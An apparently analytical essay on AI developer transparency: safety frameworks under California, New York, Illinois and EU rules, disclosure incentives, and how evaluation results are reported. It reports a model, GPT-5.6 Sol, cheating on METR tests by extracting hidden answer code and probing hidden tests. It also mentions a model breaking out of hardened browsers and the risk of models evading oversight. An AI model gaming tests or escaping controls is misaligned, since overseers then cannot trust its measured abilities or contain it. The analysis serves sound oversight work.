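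Existing public records do not make up for what developers don't share. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote. But it covers tangible harms from systems already in use and leaves out vulnerabilities and near misses, which other developers could often learn from before anyone gets hurt.

A duty to publish helps spread testing methods, because once a developer has described how it tests for biological risk, its competitors can copy the test. The duty does not help much with flaws that nobody has fixed yet, since publishing a technique for getting past a model's safeguards would inform attackers as well as competitors. A badly designed duty could also reduce what developers learn. A company that must publish every flaw it finds risks embarrassment and gains no lead over its competitors, so it may look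 less hard. To prevent this, the law would have to require companies to test their models as well as publish the results.

For these reasons developers need a way to share information with each other privately. Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it. Participants and independent experts would get information about risks, harms and safeguards, but only government would get commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. The rule gives the company with the best safety team less reason to join, because it would learn the least from the others, even though it could teach them the most. Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and an improvement to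 the product.

Some frontier developers already have a channel for sharing safety information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* lists "forums for voluntary responsible disclosure between frontier developers" among the ways companies discuss extreme risks. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers flaws that a company cannot safely publish, but it binds only members. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI were not members when Wan and colleagues compared the companies, so a lesson that Anthropic shared with OpenAI through the Forum would not have reached them.

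*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined sixteen companies that had promised, among other things, to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. All sixteen had joined some forum for sharing information. The paper found public evidence that nine shared information with other companies, and that seven belonged to a forum that discussed risks, mostly because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has joined a forum, but not how much it shares there.

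Antitrust law may also make companies cautious. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies are unlikely to break this law by warning each other about a flaw. But if they agree on how long to test a model before releasing it, or agree not to sell a certain capability, they start to look like competitors holding back supply. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding and rejected the argument that the rule protected the public from unsafe work.

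Sharing a vulnerability with competitors probably carries little antitrust risk, but a company's lawyers take the blame if they underestimate that risk and get no credit if sharing prevents an accident at a rival. A legislature could reassure them with a narrow exemption. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, and it did not cover price-fixing. A government body could also collect the information from each company and pass it on to the others. Public disclosure largely avoids the problem, because a company that publishes its test results under a legal duty has not made an agreement with its competitors.

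### Why the candid developer looks worse

A developer that discloses a dangerous capability gives journalists, customers and opposing lawyers something to use against it, while a rival that stays silent about a more dangerous model avoids that scrutiny. CDT notes that companies may see such disclosures as "reputationally risky". It expects the temptation to break transparency promises to grow as models improve, because more capable models have more hazards to disclose and delaying their release costs more revenue. Some of the 2026 incidents became public only months after they happened.

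Economists have a reason to doubt that developers will keep withholding information. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers should disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. A seller with a good product reveals its quality so that buyers don't assume it is bad. Buyers then think less of the sellers who are still silent, so the best of those discloses too, and so on through the rest.

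Suppose five developers have safety levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each knows its own level and wants outsiders to think that level is as high as possible. It can prove its level at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Outsiders know the five levels but not which developer has which, so they assume every silent developer is at the silent group's average level.

| Silent developers | Outsiders' judgement of them | Developers that gain by disclosing |
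|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

If only the developer with the worst safety practices stayed silent, outsiders would correctly infer from its silence that its practices were the worst. A disclosure law would then add no information, and a candid developer would never look worse than a silent one.

Now suppose disclosure costs 25 in the same units, to cover staff time, lost secrets and the risk of lawsuits. When everyone is silent, outsiders judge each developer at 50, so only the best developer gains by disclosing, since 90 minus 25 is 65. Outsiders then judge the other four at their average of 40. The developer at 70 can get 45 by disclosing, so it does. That leaves the three worst, whom outsiders judge at 30. The developer at 50 would get only 25 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the process stops,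 with outsiders still judging the developer at 10 to be a 30.

Expectations matter as well as costs. If outsiders had assumed from the start that the developer at 50 would disclose, they would judge the two remaining silent developers at 20. The developer at 50 would then prefer to disclose, because 25 is better than 20. With the same costs, either two or three of the same companies can therefore stay silent, depending on what outsiders expect.

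The result also depends on how much outsiders care. If a reputation for safety were worth half as much to a developer, even the best of the five would gain only 20 by disclosing, less than the cost of 25, so all five would stay silent. This matters for AI because many of the people at risk are not customers.

The argument needs other conditions that often fail for AI. One is that developers can prove their claims. If any developer could claim to be at 90 without being contradicted, outsiders would learn nothing from the claim. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM published tests of its model's risks in enough detail for outsiders to rerun them, and that no company did so for its tests of safeguards. A legal ban on false statements makes claims more believable if someone can detect false ones.

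Outsiders must also know that the developer has something to disclose. A company that never ran a test has no result to publish, and outsiders cannot tell it from a company that is hiding one. Silence can have many innocent explanations. Among the companies that refused to take part in the transparency index, one said its team was too busy and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

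Finally, voluntary disclosure depends on readers treating silence as bad news, and many do not notice when a developer is silent. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the readers assume that any silent developer is average and judge it at 50. The developers at 50, 70 and 90 still disclose. The one at 30 is judged at 30 if it discloses, but at 35 on average if it stays silent (20 by the careful half and 50 by the rest), so it looks better by staying silent.

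A public duty suits this problem because when every developer has to report, none can pass for a better one by staying silent, and readers can compare a reported failure with what is normal in the industry. In the example with a cost of 25, the duty would make the three worst developers bear that cost and lose the protection of being judged as a group, while the developers at 70 and 90 were already disclosing. This gives companies with high standards a reason to support such a law and companies with low standards a reason to oppose it. However, companies below the law's coverage threshold can still stay silent.

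### Reports that do not add up

Even candid developers can produce documents that are hard to compare or combine. Suppose one company reports that its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 85%. If each company wrote its own test, the higher figure may reflect a safer model or an easier test. A regulator cannot average the two figures to learn whether the industry's safeguards are improving.

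Wan and colleagues give an example that is not about safety. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build. Both were among the most open companies in the index. IBM reported $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, split between computing and research, with no figure for data, so a reader cannot tell whether it spent nothing on data or counted that spending under another heading.

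Even when companies use the same test, overlap between training data and test data (contamination) can distort the comparison. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, frontier developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are shared tests for matters such as fairness and safety.

A shared format mostly benefits readers, while each developer would rather choose the test on which it does best. No company can create a standard alone, and one that adopts a hard test before its rivals do will publish lower scores. A disclosure requirement can correct this only if it specifies what to report and in what form. California leaves standards and methods to developers, so every company could comply without making its results comparable with anyone else's. Legislators could set the reporting categories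 and let developers choose the tests, for instance by requiring each developer to state how many attempts it made, who made them and how many succeeded.

### What developers publish by choice

The longest record of voluntary disclosure is the transparency index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. They give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses well enough. Two researchers score every item separately and then settle their disagreements, and companies can contest the result.

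| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies prepared | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

The researchers changed how they measured both times, so the rise and later fall in scores are not directly comparable. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025 they rewrote the items and made several stricter, leaving only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They also added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

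Some of the decline in transparency scores is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Stricter items may not fully explain these drops, since Amazon's score fell by only 2. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, 74% of the companies contacted for the 2024 edition agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% for 2025.

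Scores ranged widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, although IBM does not compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets worth keeping. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers get more information when they can demand it. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little benefit in a very good one.

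The index measures whether companies volunteer information, and most volunteered less than half of what the researchers asked for. It covers much more than safety, including water use and the pay of data workers, so a low score does not mean a model is dangerous.

Companies that made safety promises to the White House have published incomplete evidence that they kept them. Wang and colleagues turned the eight broad promises that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions, then searched for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored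 zero on the promise to protect model weights (the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model).

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing, so a company could have kept the others in private, and it may have had good reason not to describe its security in detail. The wording was also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. The White House had set up no way to check on progress, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept a promise privately or not kept it at all. A good score also did not guarantee that a company would keep its promises later. Google came third, but CDT cites a March 2025 news report that the company had broken its 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new model.

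Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study and was one of the two lead writers of the California Report, so these studies are not fully independent of the case for disclosure laws. But the scores for individual items are public, so sceptics can check them.

The Seoul commitments are easier to judge because companies promised to publish a specific document, a safety framework. Four more companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR counts twelve companies that have published a framework. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six signatories had published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM, the most open company in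 the transparency index, had only summarised its existing practices instead of publishing the framework it promised, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies that signed.

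Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, and the twelve include most of the companies at the frontier. But a company could keep this promise with a document that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These criteria set a high bar for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Yet a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Because all the frameworks are public, ignorance of each other's methods cannot be what stopped companies from doing this. The paper also found phrases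 such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for a reader to predict what a company will do or to judge afterwards whether it kept its word.

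## What a published safety framework should contain

Laws in California, New York and Illinois let each large developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but require it to publish them and then follow what it published. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements by the developer about whether it follows the framework, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

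Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk, and another writes that it decides case by case whether to use them. If both release a model without outside tests, only the first has broken the law. The state can enforce the promise without judging whether it was a good one, which helps when people disagree about the right threshold.

American privacy regulation has long worked in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's violation of its own privacy policy as deception, even if no law told the company what to promise. Many companies responded by writing policies so broad that they are hard to break, and AI developers could do the same with their safety frameworks.

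### California's ten items

SB 53 does set a list of topics. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches each of the following:

1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The developer picks which ones, and there are still few to pick from.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These can have several tiers. The developer supplies all the numbers, if there are any.
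3. Applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments, and whether the safeguards are adequate, when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively".
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new public report.
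7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it.

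The list covers the right topics, but "describes how the developer approaches" is a weak requirement. On a plain reading, a developer could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it does not use third parties, and the second by naming a threshold such as "severe uplift" without giving a test for it. The law does not require a safety margin or the name of the person who makes the final decision.

Developers had already chosen to write about most of these topics. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published frameworks mostly cover capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, thorough testing of what a model can do, the timing of tests, accountability, updates, and the conditions under which the developer would halt deployment or development. California's list omits the last item, so a developer has to explain how it reviews its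 safeguards before a release but not what would make it halt deployment or development.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

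### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois copied California's list almost word for word. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, took a different approach. The dates in the table come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

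| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Binding | Optional way to comply with a binding law |
| Content | Ten items | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities |
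| Changes to the framework | New version and justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog with reasons, version number and date |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The public and a yearly independent auditor | The EU's AI Office |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have effectively created a national standard, since the developers they cover operate everywhere. A company will probably write one framework for all three, so New York's phrase "in detail" may also affect what readers in California see. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to consider further publication requirements, so officials there could require more without new legislation.

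The EU Code requires much more. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must describe and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, which are mostly capability thresholds. It must outline the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must justify it and state the assumptions behind it. The developer must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model, and through what process.

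The drawback is that fewer people can read the full framework. Developers send it to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary, so officials there can read a justification for a threshold that the public may never see.

### What to add when the threshold is uncertain

None of these four texts sets a risk threshold, so a framework has to be useful to people who think the developer's threshold is wrong. It therefore needs to state the threshold and the reason for it, how the developer measures risk against it, how much margin the developer keeps, who decides when the results are ambiguous, what happens until they decide, and how the developer can change the rules.

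METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, shows how specific a threshold can be. A model reaches its cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The threshold is set there because attackers could then automate damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire experts. Stating a number allows a reader who thinks four hours would be a better limit to dispute it directly. METR warns that the tiers are only illustrations and that the safeguards attached to them may not be enough.

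Biological risk is harder to measure. METR's draft defines the tier as expert-level guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. No quick test can establish that, so the draft presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as three earlier models whose developers had already taken precautions. The developer can overturn the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory trial. This approach is sensible when the risk is uncertain, because the company that wants to release the model has to pay for the study that might clear it.

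A developer needs a margin because tests are imprecise. Suppose the limit is a success rate of 50% and the test has 40 tasks. If a model solves 16, its measured rate is 40%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, so the true rate could be over the limit. The interval falls entirely below 50% only if the model solves 13 or fewer. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, not for the possibility that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or that users will build better tools around it later.

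A framework should name the person who decides what to do when results are ambiguous, and state what happens by default. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. That was a good decision, but it would have been more useful if OpenAI had committed to it in advance, because outsiders could then have predicted the pause and held OpenAI to it.

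The rules for changing a framework matter just as much. California gives developers 30 days after a change to publish an explanation, so a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments at release, but readers might not know that the threshold had changed. A developer can close this gap by committing in its framework to announce any loosening in advance.

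### A vague clause and a usable one

Here is a clause on cyber risk, invented but typical in style:

> If a model shows significant offensive cyber capability, the company will consider further safeguards as appropriate and may delay release until the risk is acceptable.

And here is one for the same risk that includes all six additions:

> The company treats a model as capable of damaging cyberattacks if it can solve half of all hacking tasks that take a median expert eight hours, because attackers could use it in place of hired experts. The company tests each model on 40 such tasks from outside its training data before release, before extensive internal use, and every three months during that use. If the model solves 10 or more, the company applies the safeguards in Annex B before going further. This threshold is below half to allow for sampling error and for better tools users may build.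 If the results conflict or the test fails, the chief risk officer decides within 14 days and publishes the reasons. Until then, the company does not release the model or give more staff access to it. The company announces any loosening of this clause 30 days in advance, with reasons, and does not apply it to a model already under test.

| What an outsider might ask | Vague clause | Usable clause |
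|---|---|---|
| Did the model reach the threshold? | Nobody can tell what "significant" means | Compare the published score with 10 out of 40 |
| Did the company test in time? | No timing to compare with | Compare the test date with the release date. An auditor can check internal use |
| Is the margin big enough? | No margin stated | Critics can argue about 10 against 20 |
| Who settled a doubtful result? | Unknown | The chief risk officer, with published reasons |
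| What happened before the decision? | "May delay" allows anything | The public can see a release. An auditor can check staff access |
| Did the company move the goalposts? | It has little reason to, since the clause permits almost everything | Compare the date of the notice with the dates of the tests |

The usable clause could still be bad. The company might choose the wrong limit, unusually easy safeguards for Annex B, or 40 tasks that do not resemble real attacks. But a critic can make each of these complaints precisely, and the company can answer it.

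A precise clause also goes out of date faster. METR wrote its eight-hour tier in August 2025, and a year later Astra was breaking out of hardened browsers. A company whose highest tier was the eight-hour one would have no further commitments for its next model. To avoid this, METR's template always includes at least one tier beyond what the developer's current models can do.

Even METR's template includes vague commitments, such as "best-effort" training to make models refuse harmful cyber requests and an attempt to coordinate a "non-extreme" pace of AI research. If METR could not avoid such phrases in a document that didn't have to satisfy lawyers or shareholders, companies will find it harder.

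### How the twelve frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve frameworks shows roughly how far real documents are from this. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so anyone who disagrees with a score can see where it came from.

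Overall, a framework that combined every company's best practice would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, but the size of that gap varies a lot between the four groups:

| Group of criteria | Best practice of all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

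Companies could improve their governance a great deal just by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is possible because other industries have already worked out how to govern risk. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer and an internal auditor is the obvious place to start because it does not require agreement on how much risk is too much.

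Copying would do less to improve the thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, mostly because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet. The researchers conclude that current frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

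These scores record whether a company made a commitment but not how good it was, and scoring vague prose takes judgement. The criteria also follow a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. A low score therefore partly means that a company disagrees with SaferAI about what a framework should contain.

### A precise promise is easier to break

Companies have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a developer with the usable clause above releases a model with a score of 11 and omits the promised safeguards, it has plainly broken its framework and has an obvious legal problem. A developer with the vague clause could release a more dangerous model, with a score of 30, and avoid that problem by arguing that it had considered further safeguards and found none appropriate.

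The law also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks loosely. California's good-faith exception covers statements about a framework but not failure to follow it, so a company that sets itself a strict limit and accidentally breaks it cannot rely on the exception. According to Stelling and colleagues, the fine for violating one's own framework can reach $1 million, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The early dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about how to read a passage in the company's framework, which gave any company lawyer who followed it a reason to prefer looser wording in the future.

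Legislators could require every framework to contain a measurable threshold, a margin, a named decision-maker and a default for doubtful cases, without choosing the threshold themselves. If they treated frameworks without these elements as incomplete, a company that published a vague one would face a legal risk. The EU Code goes some way in this direction. It also calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the minimum could rise whenever one company does something better than the rest. However, companies might do only the minimum, or officials might fix a format before anyone knows which measurements matter.

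Guidance is a gentler approach. A template such as METR's saves companies work and gives regulators something to compare a framework with, but it will not make a company precise if that company has decided to be vague. Guidance would be more effective if regulators also promised to be lenient about small, promptly reported breaches of precise commitments. New York's law already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so the state's attorney general could treat a small breach leniently without a change to the law.

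Another remedy is to borrow "comply or explain" from British company law, under which listed companies either follow a governance code or explain publicly why they have not. A developer that thought a numerical cyber threshold was premature could then leave it out, but would have to publish its reasons. This would work better than a compulsory number for risks that nobody can measure well yet, such as loss of control.

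### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's experience raises the question of whether a company will keep a precise promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, became the model for many other frameworks. Early versions required Anthropic to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the company had matching safeguards in place.

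Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved away from this. It relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals for its safeguards, and on regular risk reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

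Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that its thresholds had become hard to apply. Its models now passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

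The second reason is strong because a trigger is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has set it off. The laboratory trial described earlier took eight weeks and produced an interval that included zero effect. In a regular report, a developer can explain why a model has probably not set off the trigger, whereas a yes-or-no threshold doesn't allow for that uncertainty.

Critics accept much of this but think Anthropic gave up the wrong part. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all weaken their standards together.

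The critics have the stronger argument about pausing. Ambiguous test results are a reason to set a wider safety margin or to presume that a model is dangerous until better evidence arrives, as METR's draft does for biology. Ambiguity alone does not justify making a pause depend on a competitor's progress. That part of the change rests on the competitive argument, which may well be correct, but it supports a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic cannot impose such a rule alone.

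California's SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping the pause. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Even if the policy had been legally binding, the company could have dropped the pause as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

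## What to publish about each model's tests and remaining risk

A safety framework explains in advance how a developer will judge its models. The developer then has to publish its judgement of each model, usually in a system card, which comes out with the model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports every few months, which assess the risk from all their models together. In both kinds of document, developers tend to conclude that a model is below their threshold.

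Saying only that a model is below a risk threshold tells readers little if they disagree with the threshold. Under the usable clause in the previous section, a developer adds safeguards once a model solves 10 of 40 hard hacking tasks. If the developer reports only that its new model is below this threshold, the model may have solved anywhere from zero to nine tasks. A critic who would set the threshold at five cannot tell whether to worry. Publishing the score, such as "9 out of 40", lets the developer and the critic agree on the result even if they still disagree about the threshold.

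The critic also needs to know what the test represents, how hard the testers pushed the model, and how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

### What readers need to apply their own threshold

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. They revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks but not laboratory trials with human participants. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only the reporting, so a report on a poor test can earn full marks if it gives readers enough detail to see that the test is poor.

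In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the reports are still good examples of how one missing detail can change what a reader concludes.

Readers first need a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how the AI would help them. The sample text in STREAM describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. A reader who mainly worries about a well-funded state laboratory can then see that a test designed around this group does not measure the risk that concerns them.

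Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so the comparison favors Gemini.

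A test's format can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's designers later published a recommended version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's results could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the first version may have been too easy to show the difference.

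Readers also need to know about elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. A model that refuses every question about viruses may score zero even if it could answer them. The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, someone who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. None of the three companies described its elicitation fully. Reed and colleagues suggest that some details could help attackers or have commercial value, and propose that developers show those details to an independent body that can vouch for the method.

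Developers should publish a measure of uncertainty with each result, because short tests, such as the 40 hacking tasks, have wide margins of error. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons. A score of 61% on a test that short would have a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 75%. Anthropic also gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test was about recalling facts or planning an attack. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

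STREAM barely covers safeguards, which need the same treatment. A developer should publish who tried to break them, for how long and how often they succeeded. It should also confirm that the safeguards were running, because a test of how well they work doesn't show whether they were left on. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that 133 million contractor chats had gone unscreened over eleven months, ending in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

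Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is the figure readers need most and the one developers find hardest to give. Most developers describe it in words instead of numbers. In the same August disclosure, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Readers can tell that the estimate went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" would be very wide, but readers could compare it with their own limit. They also need to know whether the rating covers all the risk or only what the model adds to existing risk. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, praises Anthropic for covering both.

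Finally, a developer should publish which results would have changed its conclusion. In another STREAM sample, testers state in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because novices score 60%. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and call for more tests. None of the three companies published conditions like these for its overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without a commitment to act on it.

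### How three real reports scored

No company came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice of all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, 8 of them fully.

Much of the gap would be easy to close. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results and left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could have fixed its report by copying a line from a competitor's report or from the paper that introduced the test. The seven criteria that nobody met are harder to meet, because some of them involve information that could help attackers or competitors.

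Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own standard. They sent their assessments to the three companies for comment, and they warn that reasonable people could score some items differently. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but three reports from one spring cannot show what developers publish now.

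### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks. METR uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model runs.

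GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks it used intermediate submissions to find out what hidden tests contained. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result two other ways.

How testers score cheating matters because they can't tell from a cheating attempt whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers discard the cheats (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in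 scoring can shift the time horizon substantially.

The table compares METR's three estimates with the limits of three imaginary readers, who would want extra safeguards once a model's horizon passed a working day (8 hours), a working week (40 hours) or a working month (160 hours).

| How METR scored cheating | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Limit of 8 hours | Limit of 40 hours | Limit of 160 hours |
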